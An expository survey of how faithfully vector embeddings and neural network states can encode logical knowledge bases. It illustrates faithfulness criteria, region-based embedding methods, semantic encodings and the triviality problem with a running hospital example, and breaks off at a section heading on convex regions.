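# How faithfully vectors can encode logic, and where they cannot

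## Logic, vectors and the question of exact encoding

Logical systems and neural networks represent knowledge in very different forms. A logical system uses separate statements, each true or false, and rules for deriving some statements from others. A neural network uses vectors, which are lists of numbers, often thousands of entries long. It adds these vectors together, rescales them and passes them through simple functions. The two subjects still share a history, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who introduced artificial neural networks in 1943, thought of them as a type of logical system (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*).

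Some researchers combine logic and vectors to predict facts missing from a large database. Others want a network to follow rules its designers already know, and still others look for logical content in a network that learned from data alone. All of them need to know how much of a logic a vector can encode, and whether the encoding is exact or approximate.

### A hospital and its rules

A knowledge base consists of facts and general rules written in a specified logic. The table below shows five example rules for a hospital. Its right-hand column uses the notation of description logic, a family of logics for defining classes and relations.

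| Rule | With variables | In description logic |
|---|---|---|
| Every nurse is staff. | $\text{nurse}(x) \to \text{staff}(x)$ | $\text{Nurse} \sqsubseteq \text{Staff}$ |
| Nobody is both staff and visitor. | $\text{staff}(x) \land \text{visitor}(x) \to \bot$ | $\text{Staff} \sqcap \text{Visitor} \sqsubseteq \bot$ |
| If x supervises y and y treats z, then x may read z's record. | $\text{supervises}(x,y) \land \text{treats}(y,z) \to \text{mayRead}(x,z)$ | $\text{supervises} \circ \text{treats} \sqsubseteq \text{mayRead}$ |
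| Whoever reads a record must log it. | $\text{reads}(x,z) \to \text{mustLog}(x,z)$ | $\text{reads} \sqsubseteq \text{mustLog}$ |
| Nobody is prescriber, dispenser and auditor at once. | $\text{prescriber}(x) \land \text{dispenser}(x) \land \text{auditor}(x) \to \bot$ | $\text{Prescriber} \sqcap \text{Dispenser} \sqcap \text{Auditor} \sqsubseteq \bot$ |

The arrow means "implies", $\land$ means "and", and $\bot$ marks a contradiction, so a rule that ends in $\bot$ forbids whatever stands before the arrow. For classes and relations, $\sqsubseteq$ means "is included in", $\sqcap$ forms the overlap of two classes, and $\circ$ chains two relations.

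The hospital also lets anyone combine two of the three jobs in the last row. The table doesn't list this permission because it is just the absence of a rule against combining them. A representation that made prescribers and dispensers mutually exclusive would add a restriction the hospital doesn't have. By contrast, "may read" is a relation like any other, and the supervision rule produces new pairs for it. "Must log" is also a relation, so a doctor who reads a record and fails to log it has broken a norm (a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden) without making the knowledge base contradictory.

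We now add three facts: Ana is a nurse, Ana supervises Ben, and Ben treats Carl. Logicians work out what follows by considering every situation that the facts and rules allow. A situation, or *interpretation*, specifies a set of individuals, the members of every class and the pairs in every relation. An interpretation in which every fact and rule holds is a *model* of the knowledge base (this sense is unrelated to language models). The knowledge base *entails* a statement if the statement is true in all its models, and it is *consistent* if it has at least one model. These definitions are standard, and *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) bases its comparison of embedding methods on them. The set of all statements that a knowledge base entails is its *deductive closure*.

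Three people, six classes and five relations make 63 possible elementary facts, and therefore $2^{63}$ situations even if the hospital contains nobody else. That is too many to check one by one, but it is still easy to see what follows. In every model, Ana is staff, may read Carl's record and is not a visitor. Ben is a nurse in some models but not in others. Whether Carl is staff also varies, since a nurse can be a patient too. Nothing follows about logging either, because someone can have permission to read a record without reading it.

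So every statement is entailed, contradictory or undetermined relative to a consistent knowledge base. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) put this three-way split at the centre of *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*. Statements can be undetermined because of the *open-world assumption*, under which the absence of a fact does not make it false. If someone now adds that Ana is a visitor, the knowledge base has no models. Every statement is then trivially true in all its models, so the knowledge base entails every statement and its negation.

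### From Horn rules to first-order logic

Logics differ in what they can express and, partly for that reason, in how hard entailment is to compute. Propositional Horn rules rank lowest on both counts. An *atom* is a statement that the logic doesn't break into parts, such as "Ana is a nurse", and a Horn rule leads from one or more atoms, joined by "and", to a single atom or to a contradiction. To compute entailment, one starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats this until a round adds nothing. In the hospital example, the first round adds that Ana is staff and that she may read Carl's record, and the second adds nothing. Atoms contain no variables, so a general rule has to be written out as a list of its instances. The supervision rule becomes 27 propositional rules for three people and a million for a hundred people.

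Full propositional logic allows "not" and "or" anywhere. Suppose everyone on the staff works days or nights. The knowledge base now entails "Ana works days or Ana works nights" but neither statement alone, and no list of atoms can record that. Adding atoms round by round is no longer enough, and a reasoner has to follow each alternative separately.

The EL family of description logics has relations but lacks "or" and "not". It builds classes from class names using "and" and existential restrictions such as $\exists \text{treats}.\text{Child}$, the class of everyone who treats at least one child. A program can decide in polynomial time whether one EL class includes another, which makes the logic practical for large ontologies, the structured vocabularies of fields such as genetics. Members of the family that add $\bot$ and allow the inclusion and chaining of relations can express all five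 hospital rules, but not the rule about days and nights. Propositional logic can state that rule for each person separately, but it can express that Ana treats *somebody* only by listing everybody she might treat. The usual ranking of these logics by strength is therefore only approximate.

ALC can express both. It adds full negation to EL, which also gives it "or" and restrictions such as $\forall \text{treats}.\text{Child}$, the class of those who treat nobody except children. Basic ALC cannot chain relations, so it cannot express the supervision rule, although an extended EL can.

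First-order logic has predicates with any number of arguments, functions, and variables bound by "for all" and "there is". Most description logics are fragments of it for which an algorithm can always decide entailment. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists for first-order logic as a whole. The domain in first-order logic may also be infinite, which gives infinitely many atoms. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that this rules out the simplest way of encoding a logic in a network, which is to use one neuron for each atom.

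### Embeddings, activations and readouts

Much of the work on vectors starts from a *knowledge graph*, which is simpler than a knowledge base. It is a set of triples of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Ana, supervises, Ben). Programs that complete such graphs score every candidate triple, and they usually learn by ranking recorded triples above randomly altered ones. Mashkova and Hoehndorf object that this treats every unrecorded triple as false. It lowers the scores of undetermined triples, which might be discoveries, as well as impossible ones.

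An *embedding* is a vector, or a region of a vector space, that a method assigns to an entity, relation, concept or sentence. An *activation* is a vector that a neural network computes at one place in the network while processing an input. The embedding of "nurse" stays the same once training ends, whereas activations vary with the input.

A vector needs a *readout*, a fixed procedure that determines which statements count as asserted and which do not. Bourgaux and colleagues call this an embedding semantics and define it as a function that maps each sentence of the language to 1 or 0. To get a readout from scores, somebody has to choose a threshold. Bourgaux and colleagues remark that a fixed threshold is often hard to find, so in practice scores are used only to rank candidates.

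A small case fits on a number line. Let Staff be the interval from 0 to 10, Nurse the interval from 2 to 4 and Visitor the interval from 12 to 15, and put Ana at 3. The readout asserts membership when a point lies in an interval, "every A is a B" when interval A lies inside interval B, and "nobody is both" when two intervals do not meet. So far it asserts the right things. Now add Prescriber, ignoring the fifth rule for the moment, so that nothing ties prescribers to the other classes. An interval from 6 to 8 would be a mistake: it lies inside Staff and misses Nurse, and the readout would assert that every prescriber is staff and that no nurse prescribes, neither of which the hospital ever laid down. Running the interval from 3.5 to 11 cures both faults but leaves the assertion that no visitor prescribes. From 3.5 to 13 it works. The rules allow 8 of the 16 possible combinations of these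 four classes, and exactly those 8 occur somewhere on the line. Ana lies outside Prescriber, which leaves "Ana is a prescriber" unasserted and does not amount to denying it. (No arrangement of intervals copes with the fifth rule once dispensers and auditors come in. The trouble there lies in the shape of the regions.)

The readout also has to be simple, or exact encoding becomes trivial. Otherwise, one could turn the text of the knowledge base into a single enormous number, store it in one coordinate, and have the readout decode it and run a theorem prover. The vector would then encode the whole knowledge base without using geometry to represent its logic. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn more generally that without a principled way of representing logic, every neural network represents every possible knowledge base. At the other extreme, a vector with one coordinate per atom, set to 1 if the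 atom is entailed and 0 if not, records the hospital's 63 atoms exactly, and each value can be read directly. But it contains none of the rules, and for a thousand people it would need 5,006,000 coordinates.

The question is whether, given a knowledge base in a stated logic and a simple readout fixed in advance, vectors and regions can be arranged so that the readout yields exactly the statements the knowledge base entails. An encoding can fail by losing some of these statements or by adding others that do not follow. Weaker standards exist, such as allowing extra statements as long as they contradict nothing, and a theorem about one standard need not hold for another. Current methods seem to fall short even by related measures. Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven of them on EL ontologies, including a slice of the Gene Ontology with roughly a thousand classes. Their four criteria concern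 the order of the scores rather than exact encoding, but none of the seven methods was faithful on all four, and good ranking accuracy did not guarantee faithfulness.

### What reading beliefs off activations assumes

The same question arises in interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms what an AI system is doing, often from its internal mechanisms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding the active concepts is not enough, since a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes to whole propositions. Probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, already do a little of this. In one case he discusses, probes identify the names and countries in a text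 and match each name to its country, which gives propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Suppose such a log contains the entries "the model believes P" and "the model believes that P implies Q". A researcher who reads these off the activations assumes that the geometry can represent a conditional as distinct from its converse and from the mere presence of P and Q. If no arrangement of vectors could hold exactly this content under the readout in use, the log is wrong somewhere, however well the probe scored on its test set. A geometry that forces extra statements also makes the log unreliable, because those statements will appear in it regardless of what the network learned. It is also unclear how many implied beliefs the log should include. The two entries together entail Q, and Chalmers observes that a system that believes p arguably believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would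 never end.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

Doubts about whether vectors can hold structured statements go back to a dispute in the late 1980s over connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a network of simple interconnected units. Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked the programme in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and its expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, so the single operation of copying out the first part works for every conjunction. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels play no role in its operation and the nodes have no parts, so such a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought has no such gaps, since anyone who can think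 that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They concluded that thought needs structured symbols, and that a network could at best be the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

Simple addition of vectors illustrates their worry. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that if a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" get the same vector. "Ana supervises Ben" and "Ben supervises Ana" would also get the same vector, so the hospital could not tell from it who may read whose record.

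In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) replied with a method for mapping structured objects, such as trees, to the states of a network. The method combines the vector for each part with a vector for its position, using an operation called the tensor product, and then adds up the results. The parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity. Smolensky did not accept that networks should serve only as machinery for symbol systems, because he thought a network that only imitated a symbol system would be just as brittle as the original. Fodor remained unconvinced and in 1997 published another paper arguing that the solution still failed. More recently, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have applied the idea to trained networks and report that structures of this kind closely approximate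 the internal vectors of seven large language models.

Even perfect recovery covers only part of what the hospital needs. If we can extract the sentence "every nurse is staff" from a vector, the vector stores the rule as text. The same vector may also store "Ana is a nurse" without any simple readout producing "Ana is staff".

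## Deciding what counts as a faithful encoding

By some standards, a vector that yields "Ana is a nurse" but not "Ana is staff" is a faithful encoding of the hospital's knowledge base, and by others it is not. Bourgaux and colleagues collected the standards in use, gave them common definitions and checked nine embedding methods against them. Most of the definitions concern an embedding that *fits* the knowledge base, meaning that its readout includes every given fact and rule.

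An embedding can fit a set of statements without fitting what follows from them. In some embeddings in Box²EL, a method that represents classes as boxes, the readout includes the statements that whoever treats a child is a paediatrician, that Ben treats Carl and that Carl is a child, but not that Ben is a paediatrician.

### Statements about Ana, Ben and Carl

Five of the hospital's 63 elementary facts follow from the knowledge base: the three given facts, plus "Ana is staff" and "Ana may read Carl's record". Every readout in the table below reproduces the given facts, so testing only those facts would not distinguish the readouts.

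| Elementary facts that the readout asserts | Closed: asserts all that follows | Weakly faithful: asserts nothing that contradicts the knowledge base | Asserts nothing beyond what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three given facts | no | yes | yes |
| The five that follow | yes | yes | yes |
| The five, and "Ben is a nurse" | yes | yes | no |
| The five, "Carl is staff" and "Carl is a visitor" | yes | yes | no |
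| All 63 | yes | no | no |

Bourgaux and colleagues use "strongly faithful" for the property in the last column. A readout that only repeats the given facts has that property, so exactness also requires closure. An embedding with both properties represents as true exactly what the knowledge base entails, and we use "strongly faithful" only for such an embedding.

The row about Carl shows a weakness in the definition of weak faithfulness. Carl could be staff or a visitor, but not both. An embedding that makes both statements true still passes, because the definition compares each statement with the knowledge base separately. Region embeddings mostly avoid this problem, because a point cannot lie in two regions that don't overlap.

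Strong faithfulness is not always desirable, because people who use embeddings to predict missing facts want guesses such as "Ben is a nurse." For this use, Bourgaux and colleagues recommend strong faithfulness for the rules and weak faithfulness for the facts.

Papers on knowledge graphs often claim that a method has *full expressivity*. This means that for any finite list of facts to assert and any list of other facts to leave out, some setting of the method's parameters asserts the first list and leaves out the second. Such a method can assert the hospital's five facts and leave out the other 58, provided that somebody has already worked out the five. If a nurse called Dora joins the hospital, the definition doesn't require the readout to assert that Dora is staff.

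Nor does full expressivity guarantee that the facts and the rules fit into one embedding. Suppose Ana and Ben each keep a log, and nobody may countersign a log that they keep themselves. Ana countersigns Ben's log and Ben countersigns Ana's, which is perfectly consistent. Now represent each relation as a convex region of pairs, where "convex" means that the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Write $a$ and $b$ for the vectors of Ana and Ben. The pairs $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ lie in the region for countersigning, so their midpoint does too:

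$$\tfrac12(a,b)+\tfrac12(b,a)=(m,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(a+b).$$

The pairs $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ lie in the region for keeping a log, and their midpoint is also $(m,m)$. The two regions therefore overlap, so the readout cannot represent the relations as mutually exclusive. ExpressivE, which uses parallelograms, is fully expressive and can capture the exclusion rule by itself, but it cannot capture the rule and these four facts together.

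A method is *complete* if every consistent knowledge base has an embedding that fits it. Convex regions are not complete for a logic with mutually exclusive relations, as the example of the two logs shows. Conversely, a method is *sound* if every knowledge base that has a fitting embedding is consistent. ELEm, a method from 2019, is not sound. Suppose the hospital bans all visitors while its records still list Carl as one. ELEm represents both classes and individuals as open balls, and an open ball of radius zero is empty. If the balls for Visitor and Carl both shrink to radius zero, Carl's ball still counts as inside Visitor's, because the empty set is a subset of itself. The readout then includes both that Carl is a visitor and that there are no visitors. The training loss, the number that training minimizes, can be exactly zero in this case, so a zero loss does not prove that the knowledge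 base is consistent.

Closure and faithfulness also have weak and strong forms. The weak form requires that every consistent knowledge base have at least one suitable embedding, while the strong form requires that every embedding the method produces be suitable. The difference matters in practice because training can return an unsuitable embedding if only the weak form holds.

### Capturing the intended rules and no others

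An embedding captures a rule if every placement of entities that satisfies the rule's conditions also satisfies its conclusion. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2024) explains that, for region embeddings, this means one region lies inside another.

The hospital's supervision rule is easy to capture on a number line. Suppose "x supervises y" is read out as true when y lies 1 to 2 units to the right of x, and "x treats y" when y lies 10 to 12 units to the right. If x supervises someone who treats z, then z lies 11 to 14 units to the right of x, so the embedding captures the rule if "x may read z's record" covers that range. With Ana at 0, Ben at 1.5 and Carl at 12.5, Ana supervises Ben, Ben treats Carl, and Ana may read Carl's record, as the rule requires.

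But addition gives the same result in either order, so the embedding also captures "if x treats y and y supervises z, then x may read z's record". Suppose Ben's patient Carl supervises Dora, who is placed at 14. Ben is 12.5 units from Dora, so the embedding implies that he may read her record simply because her boss is his patient. Changing the numbers or adding coordinates of the same kind does not help. Schockaert's *Geometric Representations of Relational Knowledge for Neuro-symbolic Reasoning* gives a family example, in which the geometry that makes a mother's brother an uncle also makes a brother's mother an uncle.

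Schockaert remarks that it is usually clear how to capture a given rule, and that the challenge is to capture only the rules that follow from the knowledge base. Capturing a rule is easier because one can always enlarge the region for its conclusion. If the region for "may read" covers the whole line, the embedding captures all 25 rules that chain two of the hospital's relations and conclude "may read". To avoid capturing a rule, the embedding must allow a counterexample, a placement of entities that meets the rule's conditions but not its conclusion. With five relations there are 125 rules of the form "if x is r-related to y and y is s-related to z, then x is t-related to z". Only the supervision rule follows from the knowledge base, so a single arrangement of regions must allow counterexamples to the other 124. Each region also affects many rules, so enlarging it to capture one can remove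 the counterexample to another.

Schockaert turns this into a criterion that does not depend on who works at the hospital. The regions for the relations stay fixed while the placement of entities varies. Given any set of facts, a further fact should hold in every placement that satisfies them exactly when it follows from those facts and the rules. A lookup table of the five facts about Ana, Ben and Carl fails this test once Dora is added.

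### Which methods meet which criteria

Some of these properties coincide when the language is finite, that is, when it has only finitely many possible statements. The hospital's language is infinite if classes can nest without limit, as in "treats somebody who treats somebody who treats a child". Embedding methods normally rewrite rules into short standard forms, which makes the language finite. In a finite language, every complete method can also produce closed embeddings, since one can add all the consequences to the knowledge base and fit the result. For a similar reason, a method can be strongly faithful exactly when it is fully expressive for facts and rules together, since one can require the embedding to include every statement that follows and exclude all others.

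The table gives the conclusions of Bourgaux and colleagues. Completeness and the ability to be weakly or strongly faithful share a column because each of these nine methods has either all of these properties or none.

| Method | Representation of classes or relations | Sound | Complete, and able to be weakly and strongly faithful | Fully expressive for facts | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
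| Convex geometric models | any convex regions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Al-cones | cones aligned with the axes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ExpressivE | parallelograms | yes | no | yes | yes |
| BoxE | boxes, with a shift for each entity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Box²EL | boxes, with shifts | no | no | yes | yes |
| BoxEL | boxes | yes | no | no | yes |
| ELEm, EmEL++ | balls | no | no | no | yes |
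| ELBE | boxes | no | no | no | yes |

No method guarantees strong faithfulness, and two of the positive results on it apply only to limited logics. The result for convex models covers a logic without contradictions or inverse relations, and Bourgaux and colleagues only conjecture that it extends further. The result for al-cones covers classes with "and", "or" and "not" but no relations.

Rules that forbid something cause much of the trouble. ELEm, EmEL++ and ELBE can express "nobody treats a visitor" only as "there are no visitors", which implies the original rule but is much stronger. Such rules are common. Wikidata, the public knowledge graph, has hundreds of constraints that declare two things incompatible. Bourgaux and colleagues judged each method on the logic it was designed for, so the table doesn't rank the methods. BoxE fails on a logic that includes mutually exclusive relations,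 while BoxEL was judged on one without them.

### From network states to interpretations

With regions, the readout follows fairly naturally from the geometry. But a running network has only activations that change over time, so someone has to specify which activations stand for which situations. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) breaks this specification into steps.

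The framework starts with the *state* of the network, the vector of all its activations at one moment. At each update, every neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias and applies a simple function to the result. The framework covers networks that eventually settle into one state or approach a repeating pattern, and it uses only these long-run states.

An *encoding map* $i$ then assigns each state a set of interpretations rather than a single one, because a state may not determine every atom. If a state determines only that Ana is on duty, the map assigns it every interpretation in which she is. Some neurons may be hidden, meaning that they take part in the computation but the map does not depend on them.

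Finally, an *aggregation* combines the sets for all long-run states into one set $\mathcal M_N$, usually by taking their union or their intersection. Let $\mathcal M_L$ be the set of models of a knowledge base $L$. The network is a *neural model* of $L$ if $\mathcal M_N$ is not empty and lies inside $\mathcal M_L$. It is a *semantic encoding* of $L$ if, in addition, for every knowledge base $L'$,

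$$L \models L' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathcal M_N \subseteq \mathcal M_{L'}.$$

The simplest way to achieve this is to have $\mathcal M_N=\mathcal M_L$. The definition doesn't require this equality because a first-order knowledge base can have too many models to form a set.

These two grades correspond closely to weak and strong faithfulness. In a neural model, everything that $L$ entails holds throughout $\mathcal M_N$. Extra statements may hold too, but they are all consistent with $L$ and with one another, so Carl cannot be both staff and visitor. A semantic encoding allows no extra statements.

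Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the definition with a network of two neurons, A and B. Each has a bias of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1 and a connection to the other with weight −1.5. A neuron takes the value 1 if its total input is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Let A stand for "Ana is on duty" and B for "Ben is on duty", with 1 for true and 0 for false.

From state (0,0), both neurons receive 2 and switch on, which gives (1,1). From (1,1), both receive $2-1-1.5=-0.5$ and switch off, which gives (0,0). In the mixed states, the active neuron receives $2-1=1$ and the inactive one receives $2-1.5=0.5$, so both are on in the next state, (1,1). The network therefore ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1) wherever it starts. The literature calls these its stable states, although neither is stable alone. The state (0,0) stands for the interpretations in which Ana and Ben are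 both off duty, and (1,1) for those in which both are on duty. Together, these interpretations are exactly the models of "Ana is on duty if and only if Ben is", so the network is a semantic encoding of that sentence.

A network that stayed at (1,1) forever would be a neural model of the same sentence but not a semantic encoding, because it would also encode "Ana is on duty". To measure approximate results, d'Avila Garcez and Odense define *fidelity*, a score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 exactly when the network is a neural model. A network can therefore have perfect fidelity and still encode any number of statements that the sentence doesn't imply.

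What a network encodes depends on the aggregation as much as on the map. With intersection instead of union, the alternating network would encode nothing, since no interpretation has Ana both on and off duty. Intersection is right for networks in which each state describes only part of a situation. In another of Odense and d'Avila Garcez's examples, two neurons select one of four individuals and two others give the truth values of two predicates for that individual. The network has four long-run states, each describing one individual, so a description of all four requires their intersection.

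### The triviality problem

A different map can give the alternating network a different meaning. If 1 still means "true" for A but means "false" for B, the long-run states stand for "Ana is off duty and Ben is on" and "Ana is on duty and Ben is off". The same two neurons, with the same weights, then encode "exactly one of them is on duty".

If any map is allowed, every network is a semantic encoding of every consistent knowledge base $L$. The map can assign the whole set $\mathcal M_L$ to every state. Each long-run state then contributes $\mathcal M_L$, so taking either the union or the intersection gives $\mathcal M_N=\mathcal M_L$. (For first-order logic, one uses a set of models large enough to determine what follows from $L$.) This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so even an untrained network encodes the hospital's rules and the axioms of geometry. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give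 the version for a network with a single stable state and conclude that unrestricted maps have little practical use.

Philosophers of mind have faced this problem in an older dispute about what it takes for a physical object to perform a computation. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, summarises Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) as claiming that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. In a simple version of Putnam's construction, a stone warming in the sun passes through four states in four seconds. If we call the stone "in P" during the first and third seconds and "in Q" during the second and fourth, its steps match those of a machine that alternates between P and Q. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. If they are right, saying that the brain computes does not distinguish brains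 from walls, and saying that a network encodes a logic does not distinguish that network from other physical systems.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account requires a system to have parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the computation. The stone has no such parts, and its labels cover only what happened, not what would have happened under other conditions. Shagrir, however, argues that stricter theories of this kind are still compatible with a weaker form of the universal claim.

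### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only some maps, but every restriction excludes something that one might have wanted to count as an encoding.

The strictest restriction in common use assigns one neuron to each atom and reads all neurons in the same way, which rules out the reversed reading of B. The reading must still be fixed in advance, because the formal definition allows a rule that counts every value as "true", and under that rule the alternating network would encode "both are on duty". With one neuron per atom, the hospital needs 63 neurons and an infinite domain needs infinitely many. The *distributed* version lets some neurons select the atom while others give its truth value, as in the example with four individuals. It can handle infinitely many atoms, but no single state contains a whole interpretation, so one has to combine many states to find out what the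 network encodes.

Trained networks rarely have one neuron for each concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm computes "same or different" for each pair and then compares the two answers, and each of these steps is an "if and only if". Researchers could not find this algorithm in individual neurons or groups of neurons, but they found it after rotating the vector space of a hidden layer. This suggests allowing encodings to use any linear map. That may still be too narrow, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly non-linear way, but some neuroscientists already regard arbitrary linear maps as too permissive.

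Another kind of restriction concerns what happens when someone interferes with the network. Geiger and colleagues require that changing the network, letting it run and translating the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. In symbols,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ the algorithm, $i$ a change to the network, $\omega(i)$ its counterpart in the algorithm and $\tau$ the translation of states. The map that assigns $\mathcal M_L$ to everything fails immediately, because nothing one does to the network alters its output. The test requires full access to the network, and it cannot replace limits on $\tau$: *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted translations align any algorithm perfectly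 with any deep network.

If the match must be exact, a network that follows the algorithm on every input except one is implementing a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in, so it never makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues note that saying the network misrepresents that input requires preferring the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense also consider restrictions that look beyond the network. One could require its states to carry information about the outside world, or require the encoded knowledge to help the network learn its task. Searle's wall fails the second requirement, since WordStar does nothing for it. But the verdict then depends on the data and the training method too, so the same weights could encode a rule in one setting and not in another. Nobody has yet found general conditions for deciding when a map is relevant to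 a dataset.

A claim of exact encoding therefore has to name a logic, a readout and a criterion. Convex regions are complete for the logic Bourgaux and colleagues tested, but not once that logic includes mutually exclusive relations. The alternating network encodes "if and only if" or "exactly one", depending on how one reads its second neuron. The number line with Ana at 0 passes if the criterion is to capture the supervision rule, but fails if the criterion is to capture only what follows, because it implies that Ben may read Dora's record.

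## Choosing a geometry for relations and composition rules

The number line on which Ben may read Dora's record is a one-dimensional case of TransE, a 2013 method that represents a relation as a shift from one vector to another. Later methods replace the shift with other conditions on pairs of vectors, partly to avoid mistakes like this one.

The pairs that satisfy a relation's condition form a region, and capturing a rule again means that one region lies inside another. For rules that chain two relations, the inner region is the *composition* of their regions:

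$$X_r \diamond X_s = \{(x,z) : \text{some } y \text{ has } (x,y)\in X_r \text{ and } (y,z)\in X_s\}.$$

An embedding captures the supervision rule if the composition of "supervises" and "treats" lies inside the region for "may read". Below, $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of the first and second entity, and each condition must hold for every coordinate $i$ unless the formula sums over the coordinates. The other letters are parameters learned for each relation.

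| Method | Condition for "x is related to y" | Fully expressive for facts |
|---|---|---|
| TransE, with bands | $u_i^- \le y_i-x_i \le u_i^+$ | no |
| DistMult | $\sum_i x_i r_i y_i \ge \lambda$ | no |
| ComplEx | $\mathrm{Re}\sum_i x_i r_i \overline{y_i} \ge \lambda$, in complex numbers | yes |
| BoxE | a band for $(x_i, y'_i)$ and a band for $(x'_i, y_i)$, where each entity has two vectors | yes |
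| ExpressivE | $(x_i,y_i)$ lies in a parallelogram | yes |
| Hexagons | a TransE band, plus a lower and upper limit on $x_i$ and on $y_i$ | no |
| Octagons | a hexagon, plus $v_i^- \le x_i+y_i \le v_i^+$ | yes |
| MuRE, with bands | $u_i^- \le s_i y_i - x_i \le u_i^+$ | yes |

The last column does not reliably show how well a model handles rules. TransE handles some simple rules that ComplEx gets wrong, even though ComplEx, unlike TransE, can reproduce any set of facts.

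### Translations

TransE scores a triple by $-d(x+r,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the entities' vectors, $r$ is the relation's vector and $d$ measures distance. The best possible score is 0, reached when $x+r=y$. If Ana supervises both Ben and Dora, both facts can score 0 only if Ben and Dora have the same vector. Bands avoid this by accepting a range of shifts from $x$ to $y$. *Less Is MuRE* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2025) proves that bands can capture any set of inclusion, intersection, symmetry and inversion rules without adding others.

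As seen on the number line, bands cannot capture the supervision rule without also capturing its reverse. If "supervises" is the band $[1,2]$ and "treats" is $[3,4]$, composing them in either order gives $[4,6]$. RotatE, which uses rotations instead of shifts, has the same fault because angles add up to the same total in either order. Pavlovic, Sallinger and Schockaert (2025) note in *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* that DiffLogic, which combines logical rules with RotatE, inherits this fault.

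Translations also fail on rules where the order of composition doesn't matter. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) shows this with husbands and wives, and the same argument applies to hospital shifts. Suppose nobody works both days and nights, night workers hand over only to day workers, and every night worker takes over from some day worker. Let convex regions represent the two groups, and let a set of permitted translation vectors represent "hands over to". If Ben is a night worker at position $q$, he takes over from a day worker at $q-r$, for some permitted vector $r$. The same vector leads from Ben to $q+r$, which must also lie in the day region. Since $q$ is halfway between these two points, convexity puts Ben in the day region too, which contradicts the first rule. The embedding can therefore satisfy all three rules only if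 nobody works nights.

### Bilinear scores

DistMult scores a fact by multiplying the two entity vectors and the relation vector coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Swapping the entities doesn't change the sum, so "Ana supervises Ben" and "Ben supervises Ana" always get the same score. ComplEx can score them differently because it uses complex numbers and takes the conjugate of the second entity's vector, which reverses the sign of its imaginary part. With a single coordinate, let Ana be $1$, Ben $i$ and "supervises" $i$. The score for "Ana supervises Ben" is the real part of $1\cdot i\cdot(-i)$, which is 1, while the score for "Ben supervises Ana" is the real part of $i\cdot i\cdot 1$, which is −1. Given enough dimensions, ComplEx can reproduce any finite set of facts.

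Both methods are special cases of the bilinear score $x^{\mathsf T}M_r\,y$, where $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation $r$. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved that a bilinear model can capture "r implies s" only if $M_r=\alpha M_s$ for some $\alpha\ge 0$, apart from trivial cases. If the matrices are not proportional, we can choose $x$ and $y$ to keep the score for $r$ at its threshold and make the score for $s$ arbitrarily low.

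This is a severe restriction. Suppose that anyone who treats or visits a patient has contact with that patient. The matrices for "treats" and "visits" must then both be multiples of the matrix for "has contact with", so all three relations use the same score and differ only in the cut-off it must reach. The cut-off for either "treats" or "visits" must be at least as high as the other, so the embedding implies either that everyone who treats a patient also visits them or that everyone who visits a patient also treats them. Neither follows from the hospital's rules. SimplE, a relative of DistMult with separate vectors for an entity's first and second position, has a further problem with composition, because it can capture a rule that chains two relations only if the chain never occurs or the conclusion holds for every pair.

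These results assume that entities can be placed anywhere, and limiting the space can change them. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert describe a 2016 method that gives each pair of entities a vector with non-negative coordinates. In this method, "r implies s" holds whenever no coordinate of $r$ exceeds the matching coordinate of $s$, but the approach doesn't extend easily to other kinds of rules.

### Arbitrary convex regions

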